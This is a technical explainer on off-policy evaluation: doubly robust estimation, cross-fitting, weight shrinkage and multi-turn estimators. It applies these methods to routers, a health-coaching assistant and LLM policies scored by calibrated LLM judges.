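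Using the same rows to fit a model and to compute the estimate can bias the estimate even when the model is very accurate. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* with an artificial model whose prediction for each row is the truth plus a small fraction of that row's own deviation from it. The fraction shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, yet in their regression problem the bias still grew without limit relative to the standard error. Cross-fitting removed it. Earlier theory controlled this bias by restricting how complex the fitted models could be, but those restrictions exclude most machine learning methods.

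Skipping cross-fitting can do only modest damage in a realistic setting. Ahrens and colleagues simulated the effect of pension-plan eligibility on the savings of 9,915 households, with a true effect of about $6,889 and random forests for both models. Cross-fitting reduced the DR estimator's bias from $142 to $47 and raised the coverage of its 95% intervals from 91.1% to 94.5%. It did little for IPW, whose bias was about $750 either way, or for the direct method, whose bias fell only from $644 to $595. The bias in those methods comes mainly from errors in the single model each one uses, which splitting the data doesn't remove.

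### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov and colleagues coined the term "double machine learning" for combining cross-fitting with an estimating formula that is insensitive to small errors in the nuisance models. The DR formula has this insensitivity, which statisticians call Neyman orthogonality.

To see it, take a policy that always uses one action and move both models a fraction $t$ of the way from the truth to their fitted versions, so that $m_t=m+t(\hat m-m)$ and $e_t=e+t(\hat e-e)$. Substituting these into the product bias gives

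$$\text{bias}(t)=t^2\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{(\hat m-m)(\hat e-e)}{e+t(\hat e-e)}\right].$$

The doubly robust estimator's bias has zero slope at $t=0$. When both nuisance models' errors are small, halving them cuts this bias to about a quarter but only halves the direct method's bias, $t\,\mathbb E[\hat m-m]$.

This allows the nuisance models to converge slowly. If the outcome model's root-mean-square error shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$ and the propensity model's like $n^{-\beta}$, the bias shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$. The standard error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias becomes negligible beside it if $\alpha+\beta>1/2$. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, but one can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. If $\alpha+\beta>1/2$ and both models converge to the truth, the analyst can compute the interval as if the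 nuisance functions were known.

The condition concerns what happens as $n$ grows and doesn't guarantee that the bias is small in a particular log. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 in the outcome model and a relative error of 0.2 in the propensity model allowed a bias of up to 0.02. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error with 10,000 rows is $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.005$, a quarter of that bound. If the bias reaches 0.02, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 2% of the time. With 100 rows and the same model errors, the standard error would be 0.05 and the coverage about 93%. More rows improve coverage only if the models improve too. At 10,000 rows, both errors would have to fall to about 0.03 to guarantee a bias below a fifth of the standard error.

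Real models may not improve fast enough. Ahrens and colleagues point out that the proofs for lasso, neural networks and random forests assume the data have a helpful structure, such as only a few variables mattering, and often require special tuning. Without such structure, no known method reaches the $n^{-1/4}$ rate when there are many variables.

The choice of machine learning method can greatly change the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job posted on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using 258,352 postings and a language model's numerical representations of their text. Twelve methods gave estimates between −3.9 and 2.1. Three of them, all versions of boosted trees, predicted held-out data far better than the rest and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. A weighted combination of all twelve gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

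Cross-fitting already produces such held-out predictions, and they are useful for choosing between models. We can't use them to measure how far the best model is from the truth, because the average squared error on a held-out rating is the model's own squared error plus the variance of ratings among identical cases, and we can generally estimate only the sum from the log.

### Intervals when one model is wrong

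Double robustness doesn't guarantee that the usual interval is valid when one model is wrong. Suppose the propensity model converges to a wrong function $\bar e$ while the outcome model converges to the truth. The bias is then $\mathbb E[(\hat m-m)(1-e/\bar e)]$, and its second factor doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the outcome model is flexible and its error falls like $n^{-1/4}$, the bias can fall just as slowly and eventually become much larger than the standard error. With a simple regression, $\hat m-m$ is usually about as small as the standard error, so the bias doesn't dominate. However, the random error in the regression's coefficients now affects the estimate, and the spread of the scores doesn't account for it.

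In *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models*, Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2024) consider models with a fixed number of coefficients. They show that the usual standard error is too large if the fitted propensity model is correct and the outcome model is wrong, and can be too large or too small if only the outcome model is correct. They recommend two replacements that are valid when either model is correct.

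The bootstrap draws $n$ rows from the log with replacement, refits both models, recomputes the estimate and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. The sandwich estimator gets there by algebra. It collects the equations that determine both models' coefficients and the final average into one system, and computes

$$A^{-1}B\,(A^{-1})^{\top}/n ,$$

where $B$ is the covariance of the equations' contributions from a single row and $A$ records how their averages respond to each unknown. Some entries of $A$ carry uncertainty from the coefficients into the policy's value. When both models are right, orthogonality makes those entries zero, which is why the simple formula works in that case.

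Shook-Sa and colleagues used the methods to estimate the effect of anaemia on birth weight among 782 pregnant women with HIV in Zambia. When they kept only anaemia in the outcome model, the usual standard errors were larger than the sandwich ones, as the theory predicts. The estimate stayed near −40 grams, and every interval included zero.

Neither replacement removes bias, so neither helps if both models are wrong. The sandwich also doesn't suit most machine learning methods. For flexible models, Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, study estimators whose ordinary intervals remain valid when one model is inconsistent. They call this property doubly robust asymptotic linearity and show that achieving it requires assumptions beyond those about the models' error rates.

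When the analyst knows the propensities exactly and every answer has a rating, the usual interval is valid in large samples even if the outcome model is wrong. This holds as long as the fitted outcome model converges to a fixed function as the log grows and the weights are not too extreme.

### Where the weights come from

Recorded propensities are therefore the best source of weights when they exist. They must be the probabilities the router actually used for each request. They cover only the choice of action, so the chance that a user leaves a rating still has to be estimated.

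A classifier that predicts which answers have ratings can estimate each answer's chance of being rated. The analyst should check that it is calibrated, meaning that among answers given a 10% chance of a rating, about 10% have one. But a calibrated classifier can still be wrong for each kind of case. For example, the single routing rate of 31% that made the IPW estimate wrong in the company's log is perfectly calibrated.

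Small probabilities cause another problem, because the weight is the reciprocal of the predicted probability. If the true chance of a rating is 1% and the classifier predicts 2%, the usual measures of fit hardly change, but the weight falls from 100 to 50. Analysts often limit extreme weights by clipping them, which introduces its own bias.

The alternative is to learn the weights directly. The correct weight $w_0(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/e(x,a)$ makes the recorded cases match the target policy on average, for any function $f$ of the situation and action:

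$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_aO_a\,w_0(X,a)\,f(X,a)\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,f(X,a)\Big].$$

A function with this property is called a Riesz representer. Suppose we want the function $w$ with the smallest average squared distance from $w_0$ over the recorded cases. Expanding the square and applying the equation with $f=w$ gives, apart from a constant, the Riesz loss:

$$L(w)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_aO_a\,w(X,a)^2-2\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,w(X,a)\Big].$$

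Computing the loss doesn't require the unknown propensity. For example, say an action has a propensity of 0.3 in one situation, and the target policy always takes it. The loss is then $0.3w^2-2w$, which is smallest at the correct weight, $w=1/0.3\approx3.33$.

The Riesz loss also targets the error that matters for the estimate. The DR estimator's bias can be written as

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_aO_a\,(w_0-w)(\hat m-m)\Big],$$

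so reducing the squared error of the weights reduces the bound on the bias directly. A classifier's training objective has no such link to the weights. However, the analyst still has to choose a family of functions for $w$, which may not contain the right one, and no loss function can supply cases the log lacks.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this approach to make ratings from one group of people represent another. Their weight is the product of two unknowns: how much more common a case is in the target population than in the source, and the inverse of the probability that a rater completes the rating. They learned the whole weight with a Riesz loss, using numerical representations of the text as input, instead of fitting a model for each unknown and combining them. On three datasets with simulated sampling bias, their DR estimator had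 less bias and better coverage than methods that ignore sampling bias. This comparison supports correcting for sampling bias, but it doesn't show whether the Riesz loss works better than separate models.

### Limits on improving the estimator

If the product of the two errors is too large, the analyst might look for a better formula to combine the same two models. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, asked how much any formula could gain. They treat the fitted models as black boxes and assume only that their mean squared errors are at most $r_n$ and $s_n$. They then look for the estimator with the smallest error in the worst case that these limits allow. For the average covariance between an action and an outcome within each situation, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

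$$c\,\Big(r_ns_n+\frac1n\Big)$$

for some constant $c>0$. An estimator of the same type as DR achieves this rate.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, proved the corresponding result for the average difference in outcome between two actions, including weighted averages, which arise in comparing policies. The result holds even if outcomes are binary and the analyst knows the average outcome of one action. Jin and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation*, extended the theory to a broader class of averages.

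The proofs construct worlds that an analyst can't tell apart using the data. Each world adds many narrow bumps to the fitted outcome and propensity functions. In some worlds the two sets of bumps tend to rise and fall together, and in others they don't, which changes the quantity to be estimated by an amount of order $\sqrt{r_ns_n}$. An analyst would need several rows within the same bump to detect the difference, but almost no two rows share a bump if the bumps are narrow enough.

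So in the example with errors of 0.1 and 0.2, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than 0.02 if the analyst knows only those error sizes. To get a stronger guarantee, the analyst needs better models or more knowledge about the problem.

Balakrishnan and colleagues note that if the analyst knows how smooth the true functions are, higher-order estimators can do better by estimating part of the remaining bias and subtracting it. The distribution of the actions can matter too. In *It's Hard to Be Normal*, Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) study a model in which an action such as a dose shifts the outcome by a constant amount per unit. Double machine learning has the best possible rate in this model if the random variation in the action is Gaussian, but they construct better procedures for independent non-Gaussian variation. For a choice between two actions, they give another lower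 bound that double machine learning attains.

A worst-case guarantee also doesn't rule out another estimator that is never appreciably worse in large samples and sometimes much better. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, found such estimators for two of the three quantities that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied, but not for the average covariance. They don't establish that one exists for average treatment effects, where the higher-order correction can either increase or reduce the bias.

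Liu and colleagues' main objection concerns intervals. The lower bounds take $r_n$ and $s_n$ as given, but in practice nobody knows them, and an estimator with the best worst-case rate can still have an interval that misses the truth. Some tests can produce evidence that the product of the errors is too large for the usual theory, but Liu and colleagues stress that these tests can't confirm that the product is small enough, so a test that finds no problem is not evidence that the interval is valid, even with unlimited data.

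## Evaluating a new policy from a deployed system's logs

Routers, recommenders and assistants that decide whether to call a tool all choose from a short list of actions. Machine-learning researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, in which the system observes a context, takes one action and observes the outcome of that action only. Because the list is short, the DR estimator is easy to compute and the system can record the exact probability of each choice. The reliability of the estimate then depends largely on what the engineers chose to record.

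### What the log must contain

Each row needs four things:

- The context, meaning everything the system used to make its choice, as it stood at that moment.
- The action that the system actually took. If the router picked the large model but the request fell back to the small one because of heavy load, the action is the small model.
- The probability of that action at the time of the decision, including the effect of fallbacks and any other rules.
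- The outcome, or a mark showing that none arrived.

Engineers should store the probability rather than recompute it later, because they may have retrained the router by then, and some routers adapt continuously. Dudík and colleagues allow the logging policy to change with its own history, provided that the probability used for each row doesn't depend on later rows.

A log from a deterministic policy doesn't show how well actions the policy never took would have worked. Suppose the company's router had sent every easy question to the small model and every hard one to the large model. The log would show that users liked 60% of the large model's answers to hard questions, which are 30% of the traffic. Using the large model for every question would get 18% approval if users liked none of its answers to easy questions, and 88% if they liked all of them. Both cases would produce the same log,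 so collecting more data from this router wouldn't narrow the range.

The average weight is a simple check for this problem. If the propensities are right and overlap holds, the importance weights average about 1 over the log. Here they are 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, so they average 0.3, and the log has no examples of 70% of what the target policy would do. The check works only with the true probabilities. A classifier fitted to the same log might give the large model a 5% chance on easy questions because it only approximates the router's rule, but the log would still contain no large-model answers to easy questions to reweight.

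A little randomness solves the problem, but the standard error is larger when there is less of it. In the company's log, one easy question in ten went to the large model. With 10,000 rated questions and both nuisance models correct, the DR estimate for using the large model on every question has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If only one easy question in a hundred had gone to the large model, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

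### Tests on classification data and web traffic

For a target policy that always takes one action, and with fixed nuisance models that may both be wrong, the variance formula in Dudík and colleagues' longer paper is

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})=\operatorname{Var}\Big(m+\Big(1-\frac e{\hat e}\Big)(\hat m-m)\Big)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{e}{\hat e^2}\,\sigma^2\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{e(1-e)}{\hat e^2}(\hat m-m)^2\Big].$$

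The three terms come from differences between situations, from noise in the ratings, and from the outcome model's errors. The direct method has only a term of the first kind, so its estimates are usually very stable. Deliberately doubling every propensity cuts the last two terms to a quarter, but adds half of the outcome model's error to the estimate as bias.

In their experiments with classification data, the target policy was a classifier. They estimated its error rate, which they could also compute exactly from the full labels. The table gives the typical error of each estimate over 500 repetitions for five of the nine datasets.

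| Dataset | Cases | Direct method | IPW | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.076 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

On the two smallest datasets, even a badly biased direct method beat IPW. DR was the most accurate in four of these five cases and nearly tied for most accurate in the other. DR's advantage was larger when Dudík and colleagues used the estimates to train new classifiers. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one training method produced a classifier with a 64% error rate when it used IPW estimates and one with a 9% error rate when it used DR estimates.

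The web-traffic experiment used 3,854,689 browser cookies from visitors to an internet portal, which averaged 23.8 visits each. The cookies were sampled unevenly, with known probabilities, to test how well each method could estimate that average from the sample. DR's typical error was 13.6% lower than IPW's on average. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, IPW would need about a third more data to match DR.

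Both experiments used the exact propensities, so they are evidence that the outcome model reduces variance, but they did not test double robustness. A third experiment, in the longer paper, was closer to practice. It used logs from a search engine that had randomly chosen whether to put a web link, a news item or a film snippet at the top of its results. The search engine recorded the probability of each choice, but because of engineering constraints these probabilities were not always exact. The reward was 1 for a click on the top result, −1 for a click further down and 0 otherwise.

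Dudík and colleagues used the last 200,000 of the log's 1.2 million page views for their estimates. They first estimated the value of the logging policy itself, because they already knew it. Relative to a true value of 1, the estimates were 1.213 for the direct method, 0.995 for IPW and 0.974 for DR. The DR estimate had a standard error of about 0.012, so it was probably slightly biased, which they attribute to the imperfect logging. IPW did better than DR, presumably because the outcome model was poor.

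Any team with a log can check its estimator by using the logging policy as the target policy. A failure would point to a fault in the records or the code, but a pass is weak evidence that the estimator will be accurate for a new policy. The importance weights in this check are all close to 1, so it can't show how the estimator behaves when some weights are 50.

### Several decisions in a row

A tool-using assistant makes many choices in one conversation, and each affects what the user asks next. IPW then has to multiply the importance weights of successive turns. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the DR estimator to this case by treating each turn as a bandit problem of its own. The outcome at turn $t$ is whatever the user gives at that turn, $y_t$, plus the estimate for the rest of the conversation:

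$$D_t=\hat v(x_t)+w_t\big(y_t+D_{t+1}-\hat q(x_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_{H+1}=0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation so far, $w_t$ is the importance weight for turn $t$ alone, and $H$ is the number of turns. The outcome model $\hat q$ predicts the total outcome from turn $t$ onwards if the target policy makes all the later choices, and $\hat v$ averages that prediction over the target policy's actions. The analyst starts at the last turn and works backwards to $D_1$, then averages $D_1$ over conversations. Jiang and Li also allow later outcomes to count for less.

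Suppose an assistant decides by coin toss whether to use a tool in each of two turns, while the target policy always uses one. When the assistant uses a tool in both turns, 80% of users are satisfied at the end. The outcome model predicts a probability of satisfaction of 0.7 at the first turn and 0.8 at the second, whether or not the assistant uses a tool. Each turn in which the assistant's action matches the target policy's has a weight of 2.

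| Conversation | Share of log | IPW | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool in turn 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tool in turn 1 only | 25% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tool in both, user satisfied | 20% | 4 | 1.7 |
| Tool in both, user dissatisfied | 5% | 0 | −2.3 |

Both columns average 0.8, the right answer. The variance per conversation is 2.56 for IPW and 0.65 for DR, so DR needs about a quarter as many conversations for the same precision.

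Jiang and Li assume known propensities, which already make IPW unbiased, and say they are interested in the DR estimator only because it reduces variance. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) note in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that double robustness also holds over several turns.

The outcome model can't remove the noise in users' behavior. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the analyst assumes nothing about how one turn depends on earlier ones. The DR estimator attains this bound when its outcome model is perfect. In the example, the bound is 0.64. With ten turns instead of two, only one conversation in 1,024 would match the target policy throughout, and the bound would be about 164 per conversation. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error would still be at least 13 percentage points.

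Jiang and Li simulated a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with 100 decisions per run. DR was more accurate than IPW for all four target policies. They also simulated exchanges of 22 emails with charity donors and tested a variant of DR that removes some of the noise in how donors respond. The variant is biased unless the analyst can predict those responses accurately. It was the most accurate method for every target policy, but the model could learn the simulated donors' behavior almost perfectly, and real users would probably be harder to predict.

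Another multi-step problem arises when the target policy learns as it runs, such as a router that moves traffic towards whichever model is getting better ratings. Its earlier choices affect its later ones but not the next user's question, so Dudík and colleagues evaluate it by replaying the log. They accept each row with a probability proportional to $\pi/\pi_0$, feed the accepted rows to the learning policy as if it had made those choices, and use DR estimates from all the rows, including rejected ones. If the logging policy chose uniformly at random among $K$ actions at each of $T$ steps, the variance of IPW grows roughly like $K^T$, while that of a basic replay grows like $KT$. For two models and 20 steps, $K^T$ is about a million and $KT$ is 40.

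### Handling extreme weights

Large weights are a problem even for a single decision, and analysts usually respond by reducing them. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, give a bias formula that covers several of the remedies. If the propensities are right and the analyst replaces each weight $w$ with a smaller one, $\tilde w$, the bias can be written as

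$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\Big(1-\frac{\tilde w}{w}\Big)(\hat m-m)\Big].$$

This bias is again a product involving the outcome model's error, but the other factor is now the fraction of the weight that the analyst removed, instead of the propensity model's error. The estimate can therefore still be biased when the propensities are known, because it depends on the outcome model wherever the analyst has cut the weights.

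Clipping sets every weight above a limit to that limit. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) introduced SWITCH, which goes further by using IPW or DR for actions with weights up to a threshold and the direct method alone for the rest. In the company's log, the weights for using the large model everywhere are 10 for easy questions and 1.25 for hard ones. Suppose the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 67% approval for every answer from the large model, when the true rates are 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. The policy's true value is 81%. The table compares the remedies with the clipping limit and the SWITCH threshold both set at 5, treating the outcome model as fixed.

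| Method | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 questions | Typical error, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 81.0% | 10.4 points | 1.0 points |
| DR, clipped at 5 | 72.9% | 10.0 points | 8.1 points |
| SWITCH with DR, threshold 5 | 64.7% | 16.5 points | 16.3 points |

Clipping slightly improves the estimate with 100 questions but makes it much worse with 10,000. If the outcome model were correct, the same clipping would cause no bias and would cut the standard error with 10,000 questions from 0.9 to 0.5 points. A clipping limit copied from another project could therefore help or hurt, so the analyst needs to choose one for the log at hand.

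Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound conservatively assumes that the outcome model is wrong by the full range of the ratings wherever the estimator relies on it alone. In the company's log, a threshold of 5 would mean relying on the outcome model alone for 70% of the target policy's traffic, which gives a bound of 0.49. That is far above DR's variance even with 100 questions, so the rule would keep ordinary DR.

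Wang and colleagues tested SWITCH on ten classification datasets. Combined with DR, it did better overall than IPW, DR, the direct method and two forms of weight-trimmed IPW, and its advantage was largest when they added noise to the outcomes. Another method of choosing thresholds tended to fall back on the direct method because it underestimated the bias. They also prove that when situations rarely repeat and no outcome model converges to the truth, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPW or DR by more than a constant factor. SWITCH's advantage must therefore come from an outcome model that happens to be good where the weights are large.

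Dasgupta, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching*, decide when to use the outcome model question by question instead of action by action. If the two policies differ too much on a question, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, their method uses the outcome model for every action on that question.

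Su and colleagues derived their remedies by looking for the weights that minimize a bound on the mean squared error. If they assume nothing about the outcome model except that its predictions stay within the range of the ratings, the answer is clipping, $\tilde w=\min(w,\lambda)$. If the bound takes the outcome model's accuracy into account, the answer is

$$\tilde w=\frac{\lambda\,w}{w^2+\lambda}.$$

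With $\lambda=100$, this formula reduces a weight of 10 to 5, as clipping at 5 does, but it reduces a weight of 100 to about 1, so the rows with the most extreme weights almost drop out of the correction. In both versions, $\lambda=0$ gives the direct method and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary DR.

Su and colleagues compared clipping with the smooth formula on nine datasets, with six logging policies and with or without noise in the outcomes, for 108 conditions in all. With a fitted outcome model and the best possible $\lambda$ for each version, clipping was significantly better in about half of the conditions and the smooth formula in just over a quarter. Without an outcome model, the smooth formula was better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21. An analyst can't know the best $\lambda$, so they also used the data to choose both the formula and $\lambda$. Their recommended rule, which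 estimates the bias from the outcome model's observed errors, beat DR and SWITCH in most conditions. A more cautious rule did best when outcomes were noiseless but much worse when they were noisy, as user ratings are.

The problem is harder for recommenders that show ranked lists, because there are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order five items out of 20. Su and colleagues assume that a list's expected outcome is a sum of contributions from each item in its position, so the estimator needs weights for items and positions instead of whole lists. In their ranking experiments, shrinking these weights reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5. The assumption rules out interactions, such as two near-identical items making each other redundant.

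Self-normalising leaves the relative sizes of the weights alone and divides by their sum instead of by the number of rows. For IPW this gives

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and for DR the analyst normalises only the correction. The IPW version can't fall outside the range of the ratings. It has some bias in small samples, which disappears as the average weight approaches 1. If overlap fails, the average weight doesn't approach 1. With the deterministic router described earlier, self-normalised IPW returns 60%, the approval rate for hard questions, as if there were no easy ones.

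*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a worse consequence when developers use the estimate to search for a good policy. Moving probability to actions outside the log shrinks the denominator, which raises the estimated value without evidence that the policy is better. Even with adequate overlap, self-normalising does not always help. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), it reduced the error when some weights were very high, made little difference in a second setting and slightly increased the error in a third. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for using additive control variates to reduce noise instead. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that an analyst adds to an estimate to cancel some of its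 variation. The outcome model serves as one in the DR estimator.

The analyst can also leave the weights alone and fit the outcome model differently. In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) choose the outcome model that minimizes the DR estimator's variance, a method they call MRDR. This adds no bias when the propensities are known. For a target policy that always takes one action, the analyst can fit this model by least squares, weighting each recorded outcome by $(1-e)/e^2$.

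In the company's log, those weights are 90 for easy questions and about 0.3 for hard ones. A model that must predict a single approval rate for all questions would then predict about 90% instead of 67%. This prediction is poor for hard questions, but they have little effect on the variance. The DR variance per question falls from 1.08 to 0.75, close to the 0.74 that a perfect outcome model would give.

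MRDR did less well on real data. Su and colleagues found that ordinary DR with an MRDR outcome model was statistically as good as the best alternative in 65 of their 108 conditions, compared with 86 for plain least squares. When they also shrank the weights, the count was 18 for MRDR and 62 for a model fitted with squared importance weights. One likely reason is that the MRDR fit can depend on a few heavily weighted rows, which makes the fitted model noisy. Shrinking the weights also changes which errors matter, so the best model for ordinary DR may not be the best for a clipped version.

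### A health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied several of these methods to a language-model coach that analyses data from wearable devices. Seven students used it over 23 sessions and 350 turns, and rated 280 of the replies from one to five stars. At each turn the coach chose a tool (web search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed). Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn as a separate bandit problem and don't claim to estimate the value of whole conversations.

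The coach had not recorded its probabilities, so they fitted classifiers to estimate them, and another classifier to predict which turns users would rate. The predicted tool probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, and the style probabilities by 5. They clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most one turn (0.29%), but a turn with that weight counts as much as a seventh of the log.

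The evaluation used self-normalised inverse probability weighting for an objective score based on tool success and engagement, and doubly robust estimation for user satisfaction. A combined score gave more weight to satisfaction for users with low health literacy and to tool success for other users.

| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
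| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest combined score, but the lowest objective score and nearly the lowest satisfaction. Its lead therefore depends on how Ozolcer and Bae weighted the components. Its interval also overlaps all the others.

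They put more emphasis on differences between users. Always using a tool was worse than never using one on both measures for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, and better on both for users with high literacy and low confidence. This is a reasonable warning that an average can hide harm to some users. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so we can't use the log to separate the effect of being in that group from that person's habits.

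Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and that reconstructed propensities can bias the results, yet they conclude that the method is stable enough to guide further development without new user trials. That conclusion seems too strong. A log of this size is enough to check that the code runs, find which tools fail and suggest which groups to study next, but not to establish which of the four policies is best. A larger study could start by having the coach choose some of its tools and styles at random and record the probabilities. The analyst would then have to model only the users' decisions to rate.

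## Evaluating language models whose actions are whole responses

A router chooses from a short list, but a language model's action is the whole text of its response. The model writes that text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of a response $a=(t_1,\dots,t_L)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The importance weight is therefore a product too:

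$$w(x,a)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\pi(t_\ell\mid x,t_{<\ell})}{\pi_0(t_\ell\mid x,t_{<\ell})},$$

where $t_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens before $t_\ell$. If the target policy makes each token 1.01 times as likely as the logging policy did, the weight after 500 tokens is $1.01^{500}\approx145$. If the ratio is 0.99, the weight is 0.0066.

Two nearly identical policies can still produce extreme weights. Suppose that at every token the logging policy picks between two equally likely words, while the target policy picks one with probability 55% and the other with probability 45%. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. These factors average 1, but their squares average 1.01, so after 500 tokens the average squared weight is again about 145. Half of the logged responses have a weight below about 0.08, and several in every 10,000 have a weight above 100.

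The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single row has all the weight. In the example, 10,000 rated responses are worth about 69. If the target policy preferred its favourite word by 60% to 40%, the average squared weight would be over 300 million, and no realistic log would be large enough.

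The analyst also has to obtain the probabilities through teacher forcing, which means feeding each model the logged response token by token and recording the probability it assigns to each token. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models. Among companies hosting open-weight models, they found that it worked reliably only at Fireworks AI. Even there, when they computed weights for a target policy with the same model and prompt as the logging policy, the effective sample size was only 26% of the log, although every weight should have been 1.

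### New responses are cheap and good ratings are not

Classical off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can try the target policy. A developer with a new language model can usually run it on the logged prompts for little money, but trustworthy ratings of the new responses cost more. The developer can therefore choose whether to pay for those ratings, which the owner of an ordinary log can't do.

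| Approach | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only (IPW) | Ratings of logged responses, both models' token probabilities | Extreme weights |
| New responses (direct method) | New responses, an automated judge, some trusted ratings | The judge may make different errors on the new model's responses |
| Both (DR) | All of the above | Extreme weights multiply the judge's errors |

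The judge is usually an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs. Its scores need calibrating. If trusted raters give an average of 70 to the responses that the judge scores at 80, the calibration function $f$ turns an 80 into a 70. The developer then draws a new response $a_i'$ from the target policy for each prompt, gets the judge's score $S(x_i,a_i')$ and computes

$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f\big(S(x_i,a_i')\big).$$

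This is the direct method with the calibrated judge as its outcome model and a single draw in place of the sum over actions. The two policies' responses don't have to overlap, but the calibration has to be right on average for the new policy:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[Y-f(S)\big]=0.$$

The condition can fail even when the prompts stay the same. If the judge favours long answers and the new model writes longer ones, an answer that scores 80 may be only as good as one that scored 60 before.

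### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan compared the three approaches on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The targets were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" policy told to confuse and mislead the user. They had GPT-5 score every response and treated its scores as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much.

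The study calibrated the judge on GPT-5's scores for a random sample of the logging policy's responses, then measured how often each method ranked two policies correctly. It varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share of those responses with GPT-5 scores from 5% to 100%, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,250 runs per method.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error (0–1 scale) |
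|---|---|---|
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| New responses, calibrated judge | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| DR, smoothed weights | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| DR, raw weights | 79.1% | 0.057 |
| IPW, smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| IPW, self-normalised | 38.3% | 0.160 |

The calibrated direct method and both versions of DR also adjust for response length. The rankings include the unhelpful policy, but the typical errors don't. Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so both versions of IPW were useless for choosing between policies. In its best configuration, with all the prompts and 5% of the logging policy's responses labelled, the calibrated direct method ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Scoring cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

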